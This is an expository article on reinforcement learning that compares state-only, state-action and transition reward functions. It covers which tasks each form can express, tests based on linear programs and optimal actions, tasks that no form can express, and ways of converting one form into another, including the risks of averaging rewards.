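# Rewards on states, actions and transitions, and the tasks each can express

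## The three forms of reward and what counts as a task

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives at every step. A reward function determines this number. Designers use this function to state the task, since the agent works only towards reward. Reward functions take three forms. A state-only reward, R(s), depends on the agent's current state. A state-action reward, R(s,a), depends on the current state and the action the agent takes there. A transition reward, R(s,a,s'), depends on the current state, the action and the state that follows.

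In some settings, the choice between rewards on states, actions and transitions is a matter of taste. In others, a designer who picks a narrower form cannot express the task, or expresses it in a way that stops working when the environment changes.

### The decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics T(s'|s,a), a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a starting state. The dynamics give the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the process, so the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference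 to the future. The same restriction applies to rewards. If the state doesn't record where the agent was two steps ago, none of the three forms can reward the agent for having been there.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so an environment with 4 states and 3 actions has 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. The return of a run is its discounted sum of rewards, in which the first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, the one after by γ², and so on. The dynamics or the policy may be random, so we compare policies by their expected return. A policy's value in a state is its expected return from that state.

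Expected return has a second description that makes many later arguments easier. The occupancy of a state-action pair is the discounted expected number of times the policy visits it:

```
ρ(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)
```

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treat a policy's occupancies and the rewards as two lists of numbers. The policy's value is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Two policies with the same occupancies therefore have the same value under every state-action reward, even if they look different.

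### One equation for each form

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. By the Bellman optimality equation, this value, V*(s), is the immediate reward plus the discounted optimal value of the next state when the agent chooses the best action in s. Each of the three forms of reward gives a different version of this equation.

```
R(s)         V*(s) = R(s) + γ · max_a Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V*(s')
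R(s,a)       V*(s) = max_a [ R(s,a) + γ · Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V*(s') ]
R(s,a,s')    V*(s) = max_a Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) [ R(s,a,s') + γ · V*(s') ]
```

The three forms differ in where the reward term appears in the Bellman optimality equation. R(s) is outside the maximum, so the agent receives it whichever action it takes, and an action matters only through the states it leads to. R(s,a) is inside the maximum but outside the sum over next states, which lets the designer reward or penalize the action itself. R(s,a,s') is inside the sum, so the same action in the same state can earn different rewards depending on the next state. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) draws the same distinction: a state reward can value only the states visited, a state-action reward can also separate actions immediately, and a transition reward can single out a particular successor.

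*State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Yu, 2018) includes an inventory problem whose reward has all three kinds of term. A shop holds up to two units of a product. It pays a maintenance fee on its current stock (the state) and a cost for each order (the action), and it earns 8 for each unit sold. Sales equal the old stock plus the order minus the new stock, so the income depends on the next state. Suppose the shop starts empty and orders two units, which costs 8. If one customer comes, the shop earns 8 and the step's reward is 0. If two come, it earns 16 and the reward is 8, even though the state and action are the same.

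A state-only reward is a state-action reward that doesn't depend on the action, and a state-action reward is a transition reward that doesn't depend on the next state. With 4 states and 3 actions, the default in the experiments of Abel and colleagues, a designer chooses 4 numbers for a state-only reward, 4 × 3 = 12 for a state-action reward and 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 for a transition reward. The last figure somewhat overstates the added flexibility of transition rewards. As long as the dynamics stay fixed and only expected return matters, the 48 numbers enter the Bellman equation only through 12 averages over next states, one per state-action pair.

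### Names that clash

Papers use the names of these forms inconsistently. Ma and Yu (2018) call R(s,a) "state-based" and R(s,a,s') "transition-based". *Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping* (2019), which covers the same family of methods, uses "state-based" for R(s).

The notation can also mislead. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from R(s,a,s') and writes r(s) for its average over next states and the policy's actions. This r(s) depends on the policy, so it is not a state-only reward, even though it is written like one.

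Textbooks also differ on which form is the default. *Exercise 17.6* in Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook introduces R(s,a) and R(s,a,s') as formulations one "sometimes" meets, and has the reader convert both step by step towards R(s). *Reinforcement Learning*, the 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, defines reward on state-action pairs, as the expected immediate reward. *Value of a Policy*, a section of another artificial intelligence textbook, uses R(s,a,s') by default. So does *Part 1*, the opening lesson of OpenAI's Spinning Up course, which adds that authors frequently simplify it to one of the other forms. In Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a single function gives the joint probability of the next state and the reward, and R(s,a) and R(s,a,s') are both expected values derived from it. A theorem about "the reward function" in one of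 these traditions need not hold in another, and the only reliable check is to see which arguments the function takes.

### Two rooms

A very small environment is enough to show the forms at work. Two rooms, L and R, share a door. In either room the agent can stay, which leaves it where it is, or move, which takes it to the other room. The discount factor is 0.9 and a coin toss settles the starting room. Here is one reward of each form:

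- The state-only reward pays 1 in room R and 0 in room L.
- The state-action reward pays 1 for staying, in either room, and 0 for moving.
- The transition reward pays 1 when the agent passes from L to R, and 0 otherwise.

There are four deterministic policies, and their expected returns are as follows.

| Policy | 1 for being in R | 1 for staying | 1 for passing from L to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never move | 5 | 10 | 0 |
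| Go to R and stay there | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to L and stay there | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Always move | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In the second row, for example, the agent starts in L half the time and moves once to R. Otherwise it starts in R, and in both cases it then stays there for good. The pair "move in L" therefore has an occupancy of 0.5, and the pair "stay in R" has an occupancy of 9.5. The state-only reward is earned for time in R and the state-action reward for staying, so both total 9.5. The transition reward is earned only for the move from L to R, so it totals 0.5.

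The Bellman equation gives the same answer for the best policy. Under the state-only reward, the best values are 10 in room R (1 now, plus 0.9 × 10) and 9 in room L (0 now, plus 0.9 × 10), which average 9.5.

A different agent does best in each column. In the first column, the agent that never moves and the one that always moves tie at 5 because both split their discounted time evenly between the rooms, on average over the coin toss.

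In this simple version the action determines the outcome, so the transition reward has no real advantage over a state-action reward that gives 1 for moving in L. It gains one if the door sticks one time in five, leaving the agent where it was, because it still gives 1 only when the agent gets through. A state-action reward has to give the same amount whether the attempt succeeds or fails, so the closest it can get is the average, 0.8 per attempt.

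### What counts as a task

Asking which tasks a form of reward can express requires a definition of a task that does not presuppose a reward. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. This separates what Alice wants from whether a reward can convey it to Bob. The common definition of a task as a goal or a best policy does little to distinguish among policies that fall short of the best. In a grid with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal quickly" does not separate an agent that walks into the fire from one that idles at the start, though Alice may care a great deal about the difference. Abel and colleagues therefore use three richer notions of a task.

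A set of acceptable policies is any non-empty collection of deterministic policies. The two rooms have 15 such sets. A reward realises a set when all the policies in it have the same value from the start and every policy outside it has a strictly lower value. Abel and colleagues treat this strict standard as canonical, but they also define a looser one, which lets the acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every policy outside the set. The reward for staying realises the set {never move} by the strict standard. It realises the set "anything except always moving" only by the looser standard, because the three acceptable policies have values of 10, 9.5 and 9.5, while always moving has a value of 0.

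An ordering ranks policies, though Alice may leave some pairs unranked. A reward realises the ordering when the policies' values from the start state agree with every comparison she has made, including ties. The state-only reward in the table realises the ordering "going to R is best, going to L is worst, and the other two are equally good". Under the strict standard, a set of acceptable policies is the special case of an ordering with only two ranks.

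An ordering of trajectories ranks runs of a fixed length N, each a list of N state-action pairs. A reward realises the ordering when the runs' discounted returns fall in the same order. For example, under the reward for staying, a two-step run that begins in L returns 1.9 for staying twice, 1 for staying and then moving, 0.9 for moving and then staying, and 0 for moving twice. Each return is calculated from what happened in that run, so there is no averaging over possible outcomes. This notion suits instructions about how the agent reaches a goal. The paper's example is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else a subgoal in under twenty. The notion fits transition rewards a little awkwardly, because the last reward depends on the state after the final action, which a list of N state-action pairs leaves out.

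Both notions of task that concern policies compare them only by their value from the starting state. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches therefore have equal value under every reward, which is why the two-room example starts with a coin toss. The paper assumes a single starting state, but this loses no generality, since one can add a state from which every action leads to the desired mix of starting states.

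Abel and colleagues allow a reward to depend on states, state-action pairs or whole transitions, but they never compare the three forms. Their proofs use whichever form is convenient, such as R(s,a) for the return of a trajectory and a reward on the next state for a result about computational difficulty. Their main finding is that some tasks can't be expressed in any of the forms, such as "always move in the same direction, whichever it is" on a grid. The comparison matters little for that finding, but someone choosing between the forms needs it. They also hold the states and actions fixed, which is an important restriction because a designer who can add the last action to the state can express tasks that were otherwise inexpressible.

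In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto advise that a reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning but not for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose. Strictly applied, this advice favours rewards on outcomes over rewards on actions. But the same chapter proposes a small penalty for jerky motion in a robot arm, where the manner of moving is part of what the designer wants. Whether the action belongs in the reward depends on the task, which is a reason to settle the task first.

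Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, generalise this order of work. They compare a reward to a sentence. The numbers are notation, and their meaning is a set of preferences over behaviour. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Multiplying every number in the two-room rewards by ten and adding three leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the meaning stays the same. On this view, R(s), R(s,a) and R(s,a,s') are three notations, and we can ask which preferences a designer can express in each and, separately, how convenient each is to compute with. Abel and Ho do not distinguish the three forms themselves; their list of goal languages has a single entry for Markov reward, alongside others such as temporal logic.

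They also overstate the 2021 result in their summary, saying that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. The original theorem is only that some do. An environment with a single state is a counterexample to the stronger claim, because a state-action reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others can express any set of acceptable policies.

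## Testing whether a task fits a given form of reward

Whether a task fits a form of reward depends on the environment, so the tests below assume that the dynamics and discount factor are known and fixed, and that the agent maximises expected return. Under these conditions, transition rewards can express no more tasks than state-action rewards, at least among tasks that compare policies. State-only rewards can express fewer than either.

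### Averaging out the next state

A designer can turn any transition reward into a state-action reward by replacing it with its expected value over next states:

```
R̄(s,a) = Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s')
```

Every policy keeps its expected return. Whenever the agent takes action a in state s, the next state follows the probabilities T(s'|s,a), whatever the policy and whatever happened before, so the expected reward for that step is R̄(s,a). Adding up the steps gives a sum over occupancies:

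```
expected return = Σ_s,a ρ(s,a) Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s') = Σ_s,a ρ(s,a) R̄(s,a)
```

Because the door sticks one time in five, the reward for passing from room L to room R averages 0.8 for moving in L and 0 for everything else. An agent that always moves has an occupancy of 5 for moving in L, so its expected return is 5 × 0.8 = 4 under both the original reward and the averaged one.

State-action rewards can therefore express every ordering of policies that transition rewards can. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists this kind of replacement among the changes to a reward that preserve the ordering of policies. The result depends on ranking policies by expected return, and it can fail for risk-sensitive objectives, which also account for how much returns vary.

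The sum is simpler still for a state-only reward, because R(s) is the same for every action. A policy's expected return then depends only on how much discounted time it spends in each state, so two policies that divide their time in the same way tie under every state-only reward. In the two rooms, never moving and always moving tie for this reason, even though a designer might regard them as opposites. Going to R spends as much extra time in room R as going to L spends in room L, so only three rankings of the four policies are possible: going to R is best and going to L worst, with the other two tied in between; the order is reversed; or all four tie.

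### A linear program for rankings

In larger environments a computer can do this check. Abel and colleagues work out the occupancies of each policy that the task mentions, then treat the rewards as unknowns. "Policy 1 is better than policy 2" becomes a linear inequality:

```
Σ_s,a R(s,a) · ( ρ1(s,a) − ρ2(s,a) ) ≥ ε
```

Each tie between policies becomes an equation. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, then finds the rewards within fixed bounds that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, those rewards express the task, and otherwise no reward does. Requiring ε to be above zero excludes the useless solution in which every reward is zero and all policies tie.

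The same program tests state-only rewards if we first sum each state's occupancies over its actions, which leaves one unknown per state. Transition rewards don't require a separate program because of the averaging identity.

Abel and colleagues show that a set of acceptable policies only needs to be compared with its neighbours, the policies outside the set that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. An agent can improve any unacceptable policy one state at a time until it is optimal, and it has to pass through a neighbour to enter the set. A reward that makes the acceptable policies better than all the neighbours therefore makes them better than every policy outside the set. With 4 states and 3 actions, each policy has 8 neighbours, so a task with two acceptable policies needs comparisons with at most 16 policies instead of all 79 outside the set.

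The program runs in polynomial time in the size of its input, but a full ranking of policies is a very large input because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The program also requires rewards that can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that if the designer has to pick each reward from a finite list, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known.

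### Which actions a reward can make optimal

Many designers care only about which behaviour is best, and they can use a more direct test. Let o(s) be the nonempty set of actions the designer accepts in state s. Skalse and Abate prove in Proposition 1 that, for any choice of o, some reward makes exactly these actions optimal. Their reward is 0 for an action in o(s) and −1 for any other, so a state-action reward is enough. An agent that takes only acceptable actions has a value of 0 from every state, and each unacceptable action reduces its return.

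The converse also holds: the optimal policies under any reward are exactly those that choose, in each state, among some set of best actions. This is because all optimal policies share the same values for every action in every state. ("Optimal" here means optimal from every state, not only from the start.)

State-only rewards have to meet a further condition. A state-only reward can make exactly the actions in o(s) optimal if and only if there is a function v, which assigns a number to each state, such that for every state s:

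```
o(s) = the actions a that maximise Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s')
```

The designer must be able to score the states so that the acceptable actions are always the ones with the highest expected score at the next step.

To prove this, suppose first that some state-only reward makes exactly o(s) optimal. R(s) is outside the maximum in the Bellman equation, so the optimal actions are those with the highest expected V*(s'), and v = V* satisfies the condition.

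Now suppose that some v meets the condition, and define the reward as follows:

```
R(s) = v(s) − γ · max_a Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s')
```

If we put this reward into the Bellman equation with v in place of V*, the two terms with the maximum cancel, leaving v(s) on both sides, so v is a solution. It is the only solution when γ is below 1, because applying the right-hand side of the equation to two different value functions multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. So v is the optimal value function, and the optimal actions are those that maximise the expected v(s'), which are the actions in o(s).

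Batra uses a similar construction for state-action rewards. Leaving out the maximum gives the reward v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s'), which makes every action optimal and still has v as its optimal value function. Subtracting 1 from the reward for each action outside o(s) then makes exactly the actions in o(s) optimal without changing v. A designer can therefore choose the optimal values and the optimal actions independently with a state-action reward, whereas the values determine the actions with a state-only reward.

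The discount factor doesn't appear in the condition on v, so a task that fails the test at γ = 0.9 also fails at every other γ between 0 and 1.

### "Always move" and other failures

Suppose the task in the two rooms is to move at every step. In L, moving leads to R and staying leads to L, so moving is uniquely optimal there only if v(R) is above v(L). In R, it is uniquely optimal only if v(L) is above v(R). These conditions contradict each other, so no state-only reward makes "always move" uniquely optimal. A state-action reward of 1 for moving does. Always moving then returns 10, and the best other deterministic policy returns 0.5.

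"Never move" also fails, because staying put in both states would be the only optimal policy only if L had a higher reward than R and R had a higher reward than L. Of the four deterministic policies, only going to R and going to L can be the unique optimum under a state-only reward.

Suppose an agent can always stay where it is and its moves always succeed. If a policy is the only optimal one under a state-only reward, the value v must rise with every move, so the agent keeps moving to states of higher value until it reaches one where it stays. A robot patrolling a building in circles would need v to rise with every move and still return to its starting value after each lap, which is impossible. Unless the designer enlarges the state, the patrol needs a reward that depends on the action or the transition.

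A state-only reward can fail to express a task even when transitions are random. Batra gives an example with two states, 0 and 1. Action a leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 from state 0 and 0.3 from state 1, while action b does so with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Action b is more likely to lead to state 1 from either state, so it is the only optimal action in both states if state 1 has the higher reward, and a is if state 0 does. No state-only reward can therefore make the agent prefer a in one state and b in the other.

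Other failures can be found by looking at a single state. Suppose the agent can walk or run through the door, and both actions lead to the same room, but running uses more energy. The expected v(s') is the same for both, whatever v is, so a state-only reward makes both optimal or neither. A state-action reward can favor walking by being slightly lower for running. Sutton and Barto's penalty for jerky motion in a robot arm is a similar case, unless the state records how jerkily the arm has been moving.

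A state-only reward also can't make an action the only optimal one if its outcome is a random mix of other actions' outcomes. If a button in room L sends the agent to either room with equal probability, the expected v(s') of pressing it is halfway between the values for staying and moving, so it can't be higher than both.

### The condition of Ng and Russell

The test on v has an older relative in inverse reinforcement learning, which is the problem of working out a reward from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition for a state-only reward and a policy that takes the same action, a1, everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

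```
(P_a1 − P_a) (I − γ P_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0
```

Here P_a is the matrix of next-state probabilities for action a, I is the identity matrix and R is the list of rewards. The inequality has to hold in every state. Since (I − γ P_a1)^(-1) R is the policy's value function, the inequality compares the expected value of the next state after a1 with its expected value after a. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it by writing out the condition that a1 is at least as good as a and cancelling R(s), which appears on both sides. Batra proves the same result for policies that take different actions in different states.

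For "always move" in the two rooms, the left-hand side is 10/19 × (R(R) − R(L)) in room L and 10/19 × (R(L) − R(R)) in room R. Neither can be negative, so the two rooms must have the same reward, which makes every policy optimal.

The main difference between the two tests is that Ng and Russell's inequality allows ties, while the test on v requires a strict gap between the actions in o(s) and all others. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the inequality for every policy, so passing it gives a designer very little information. The two conditions are otherwise equivalent, since each v corresponds to exactly one R once the policy is fixed.

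A state-action reward can break ties between optimal policies. Batra shows that if a policy is optimal, adding any positive bonus to the actions it takes makes it the only optimal one. For example, if the reward is zero in both rooms, a bonus of 0.01 for moving makes always moving the only optimal policy.

### Rankings of individual runs

State-action and transition rewards are no longer equivalent when the designer ranks individual runs, because the return of a single run involves no averaging.

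A lamp is initially off. At each step the agent can only wait, and the lamp then turns red or blue with equal probability. The designer wants every run whose first two colours match to rank above every run whose first two colours differ. A transition reward can produce this ranking by giving 1 when the lamp goes from red to red or from blue to blue, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a state-action reward is x for waiting while the lamp is red and y for waiting while it is blue. The reward for waiting while it is off is the same in every run, so we can ignore it. The rest of each run's return is as follows.

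| First colour | Second colour | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | γx + γ²x |
| Blue | Blue | γy + γ²y |
| Red | Blue | γx + γ²y |
| Blue | Red | γy + γ²x |

The returns of the two matching runs add up to (γ + γ²)(x + y), and so do those of the two non-matching runs, so the matching runs can't both have higher returns than both non-matching runs. If the run ends as soon as the second colour appears, a state-action reward is even less able to express the task, because it doesn't depend on the second colour.

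Averaging the transition reward gives the correct expected value of 0.5 for waiting under either colour, but the average no longer distinguishes one run from another. This matters in preference-based reinforcement learning, where people may compare recorded runs. Abel and colleagues cite this practice when they introduce orderings of trajectories. If the comparisons depend on chance outcomes, a reward model that takes only the state and the action may be unable to fit them.

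When every action has a deterministic outcome, state-action rewards can express the same tasks as transition rewards. The next state is then a function of s and a, so a state-action reward can match a transition reward at each step. State-only rewards are still less expressive, because they give equal returns to two runs that pass through the same states, even if the agent walked through the door in one and ran through it in the other.

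### Tasks that no form can express

A transition reward can express the lamp task because both colours appear in a single transition. None of the three forms can express a task that depends on a match between two choices made at different steps. Abel and colleagues prove this with a task named after the logical function XOR ("one or the other but not both"). The task has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state.

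In the two rooms, the acceptable policies for this task are going to R and going to L. One could describe it as "end up in the same room wherever you start, no matter which room". In each room, the agent moves under one policy and stays under the other. By Skalse and Abate's proposition, a reward that makes both policies optimal must therefore make both actions optimal in both rooms. Never moving and always moving then become optimal too, because whether an action is optimal in one room can't depend on what the agent does in the other.

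The occupancies of the four policies give the same result in numbers. Writing V for a policy's expected return, the following equation holds for every reward of every form:

```
19 · V(never move) + V(always move) = 10 · V(go to R) + 10 · V(go to L)
```

Both sides have a total weight of 20. If going to R and going to L each had a higher value than the other two policies, the right-hand side would be larger than the left. The XOR task therefore fails even the looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value.

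The opposite task also fails, though a designer could easily want it. Skalse and Abate study objectives that combine several rewards, including maximising the smaller of two expected returns. If these returns are the time spent in L and the time spent in R, the agent should divide its time evenly between the two states. Never moving and always moving both score 5, and the other two policies score 0.5. The equation rules out this ranking. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a single reward can reproduce the ranking from such a combination only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards gives the same ranking.

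For the two rooms we can count how many tasks fit each form.

| Kind of task | State-only reward | State-action or transition reward |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable policies equal in value and above the rest (15 sets) | 3 | 9 |
| Acceptable policies above the rest but free to differ (15 sets) | 5 | 13 |
| Rankings of the four policies without ties (24 rankings) | 0 | 12 |

Abel and colleagues note that the XOR task cannot be expressed even if the designer may also choose the discount factor or the dynamics. They also give a version for trajectories, in which the agent acts once in each state and should use a different action each time. This version cannot be expressed either, by the same arithmetic as in the lamp example. Skalse and Abate add that no reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. If all three moves are optimal, so is any mixture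 of them, including always playing rock.

### How often tasks fail

Abel and colleagues also estimated how common inexpressible tasks are. They generated small random environments, by default with 4 states, 3 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each point on their graphs, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the linear program on each. They varied six features: the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the dynamics, the number of acceptable policies, and how much these policies differed. In nearly all cases, some sets were inexpressible. Clearly more sets were expressible under the looser standard than under the strict one, and the proportion of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became more different.

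Skalse and Abate's proposition explains that last trend. A set of two policies meets the strict standard only if they differ in exactly one state, because otherwise mixing their actions would give further optimal policies. With 4 states and 3 actions, 324 of the 3,240 pairs of deterministic policies differ in exactly one state. If every state is reachable, a randomly drawn pair therefore has a one-in-ten chance of being expressible, whatever the dynamics.

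The experiment doesn't compare the forms of reward, and no published study seems to have compared them by the tasks they can express. State-only rewards can succeed on at most one in ten of those random pairs. How far below that they fall depends on the dynamics, since the test on v involves T, and could be measured by rerunning the experiment with one unknown per state.

Batra compares all three forms by how much one could learn about the dynamics from knowing the optimal actions for every reward of a given form, which is a different question from whether a task fits that form. Transition rewards reveal the most and state-only rewards the least. This is compatible with the averaging identity because the identity holds the dynamics fixed, while Batra compares environments with different dynamics.

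*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramani, Williams and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of ways to state an objective. It covers 17 formalisms and establishes, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether one can express every ordering of policies that the other can. Ordinary Markov rewards appear only once, as R(s,a,s'). The averaging identity shows that R(s,a) is equally expressive, and the two-room example shows that R(s) is strictly less expressive.

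Some of the alternatives, such as linear temporal logic, can express orderings of policies that no Markov reward can. Linear temporal logic is a language for statements such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal". A small change in a policy changes its expected return only slightly, but can abruptly change the probability that such a statement is true. Markov rewards can also express orderings that linear temporal logic cannot, because a statement about a run can only be true or false.

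### Writing down the answer

An obvious objection to Skalse and Abate's reward is that a designer who can assign 0 to the right actions and −1 to the wrong ones already knows what to do in every state. The reward then encodes the finished policy, leaving the agent nothing to work out. Skalse and Abate themselves call the problem "rather trivial" when the task is a single deterministic policy. If this is the only advantage of R(s,a) over R(s), it is a small one.

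Such a reward can also be bad at ranking imperfect policies. In the earlier grid with a goal square and a fire square, an agent that walks straight into the fire makes at most a few wrong moves before the run ends. One that idles at the start makes a wrong move at every step, for a return of −10 at a discount factor of 0.9. The reward therefore ranks walking into the fire above doing nothing. Skalse and Abate, like Subramani and colleagues, prefer to define tasks as orderings of policies because training rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so the ranking of the other policies affects what the designer gets.

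A second experiment by Abel and colleagues tested how a reward computed from the acceptable policies affects learning. They used a grid of this kind in which the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. Only two policies were acceptable, both very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent aims at right angles to the safe direction of travel and relies on slipping to make progress. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies when given a reward from their linear program, but settled on slightly different behaviour when given the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Abel and colleagues say they expected the faster learning, given how much knowledge the set of acceptable policies contains.

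The objection applies to particular state-action rewards, not to the form itself. A designer who penalizes running by 0.1 and walking by 0.05 doesn't need to know the best route or whether running is ever worthwhile. The agent still has to weigh the penalty against the time saved. State-only rewards are open to the same objection. To build R(s) from v in the proof above, the designer needs the dynamics and a score for every state, and those scores must already pick out the right actions, whereas Skalse and Abate's reward requires only the list of right actions.

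The objection doesn't apply to the impossibility results. Even a designer who knows the complete solution to "always move" and is willing to write it into the reward can't do so with R(s).

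## Converting one form into another

A designer sometimes has a reward in one form and an algorithm or theorem that requires another. There are two ways to convert it. The first is to average the reward over possible next states, which turns a transition reward into a state-action reward without changing the states. The second is to enlarge the state to include whatever the reward depends on, such as the last action or the previous room, so that a state-only reward can replace the original.

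Averaging transition rewards over next states is safe if the designer cares only about expected return and the dynamics stay fixed. Enlarging the state can also preserve how much returns vary from run to run. But the agent must be able to observe the added information, and it can then use policies that depend on that information, which can change its behavior.

### An intermediate state for each action

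Russell and Norvig's exercise on these conversions is to construct a new decision process whose optimal policies correspond exactly to those of the original. aimacode's *17. Making Complex Decisions* prints the exercise without a solution. Averaging the reward over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, converts R(s,a,s') to R(s,a). Converting R(s,a) to R(s) requires extra states, because some state-action rewards have no state-only equivalent on the original states.

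The usual solution splits every step in two by adding an intermediate state for each state-action pair (s, a), to represent the agent having just chosen a in s.

- In an ordinary state s, action a always leads to the intermediate state (s,a). Ordinary states pay 0.
- In (s,a) the agent has nothing to decide. It receives R(s,a)/√γ and passes to s' with probability T(s'|s,a).
- The discount factor is √γ instead of γ.

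The agent makes its choice number t (counting from 0) at half-step 2t and receives the reward for it at half-step 2t + 1. Each reward therefore counts for as much as it did before:

```
(√γ)^(2t+1) · R(s,a)/√γ = γ^t · R(s,a)
```

The Bellman equations match too. If U stands for the optimal values in the new process, then

```
U(s)   = √γ · max_a U(s,a)
U(s,a) = R(s,a)/√γ + √γ · Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) U(s')
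```

Substituting the second line into the first gives the Bellman equation for the original state-action reward.

The two-room example needs four intermediate states. With γ = 0.9, the new discount factor is about 0.949, and the reward of 1 for moving becomes about 1.054 in the states "moving in L" and "moving in R". Always moving gives a return of 10, as it did under the state-action reward.

Forgetting to change the discount factor is a more serious mistake than forgetting to divide by √γ. The agent would discount by 0.81 per full step, so a reward ten steps away would count for 0.12 instead of 0.35, which can change the best policy. The second mistake only shrinks every return by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change as long as the ordinary states have zero reward.

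Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, works out the version for transition rewards, with one intermediate state per transition. Action a in state s leads to the intermediate state for (s,a,s') with probability T(s'|s,a). The reward in that state is R(s,a,s')/√γ, and the next state is always s'. Busa offers this as the conversion from R(s,a,s') to R(s,a), and says only that R(s) follows by "the same principle". No further conversion is needed, because each intermediate state has only one action, so the reward there already depends on the state alone.

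The construction for state-action rewards has |S| + |S||A| states, and the one for transition rewards has |S| + |S|²|A|. With 4 states and 3 actions, these come to 16 and 52 states. A designer who cares only about expected return can average the transition rewards over next states and then use the smaller construction.

The agent makes no decisions in the intermediate states, so the old and new policies correspond one to one. The main complication is that the environment now takes twice as many steps, so a limit of 100 steps per run has to become 200.

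### Remembering the previous room

Another way to enlarge the state is to record where the agent was one step earlier, while keeping the original time steps. With the original two rooms as states, no state-only reward makes "always move" the only optimal policy. Suppose instead that each state consists of the previous room and the current one. The four states are then LL, LR, RL and RR, where LR means that the agent was in L and is now in R. A run begins in LL or RR, as if the agent had just stayed put.

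A state-only reward of 1 in LR and RL, and 0 in the other two, now makes always moving the only optimal policy. In room L, moving leads to LR and staying leads to LL, so the test on v from the previous section requires v(LR) to be above v(LL). In room R it requires v(RL) to be above v(RR). These two requirements contradicted each other on the original states, but both can hold now because they concern four different states.

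With this reward, an agent that always moves gets a return of 9 instead of 10, because it receives the reward for each move one step later, in the state the move led to. Raising the reward to 1/0.9, or about 1.11, brings the return back to 10.

The designer has to choose the memory to suit the task. If a door sometimes sticks, the previous room shows whether the agent got through, but not whether it tried, so a reward for trying also requires remembering the last action. A penalty for running through the door requires this too, because walking leads to the same room.

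### What averaging loses

Suppose a run ends after one attempt to get from L to R through the sticking door. The original reward is either 1 or 0, while the averaged reward is always 0.8. The return is therefore at least 0.9 with probability 0.8 under the original reward and with probability zero under the averaged one.

Conversion matters for risk-sensitive objectives such as Value-at-Risk, a measure from finance. In one version, the agent maximises its probability of reaching a target return. In the other, it maximises the target it can reach with a fixed probability.

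*Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (Ma and Yu, 2016) shows the effect in a two-period version of its inventory problem. The shop again starts empty, pays 8 to order two units and earns 8 per sale, but there is no maintenance fee and each unit left at the end is worth 1. Demand is zero, one or two units with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The same policy maximizes the expected total under both the original and averaged rewards, but the shop's best chance of making at least 7.5 is 0.6875 under the original reward and 0.25 under the averaged one.

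The gap is easy to trace. The shop does best to order two units at once and nothing afterwards.

- If both units sell in the first period (probability 0.25), it is 8 ahead and has reached the target.
- If one sells (0.5), it has broken even, and the other unit sells in the second period with probability 0.75.
- If neither sells (0.25), it is 8 behind and needs to sell both in the second period, which has a probability of 0.25.

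These chances add up to 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.0625 = 0.6875. Under the averaged reward, the first period always counts as 0. The second counts as 8 for a shop with two units left and 6 for a shop with one, so only a shop that sold nothing in the first period reaches 7.5. In reality, that shop is the least likely to reach the target.

In their later work, Ma and Yu measured the error over a long run for a shop that always restocks to two units, with a discount factor of 0.95. They simulated the distribution of returns and compared it with two estimates, one using the averaged reward and the other an enlarged state. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions was 0.145 with averaging and 0.012 with the enlarged state. They then went through all the deterministic policies to compute the Value-at-Risk function, which gives the best achievable probability of reaching each target. Averaging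 changed this function by up to about 0.150, so a shop could misjudge its best chance of reaching a target by about 15 percentage points.

These figures come from one very small shop, and both estimates assume normally distributed returns. They show that the error can be large, but they don't measure its typical size.

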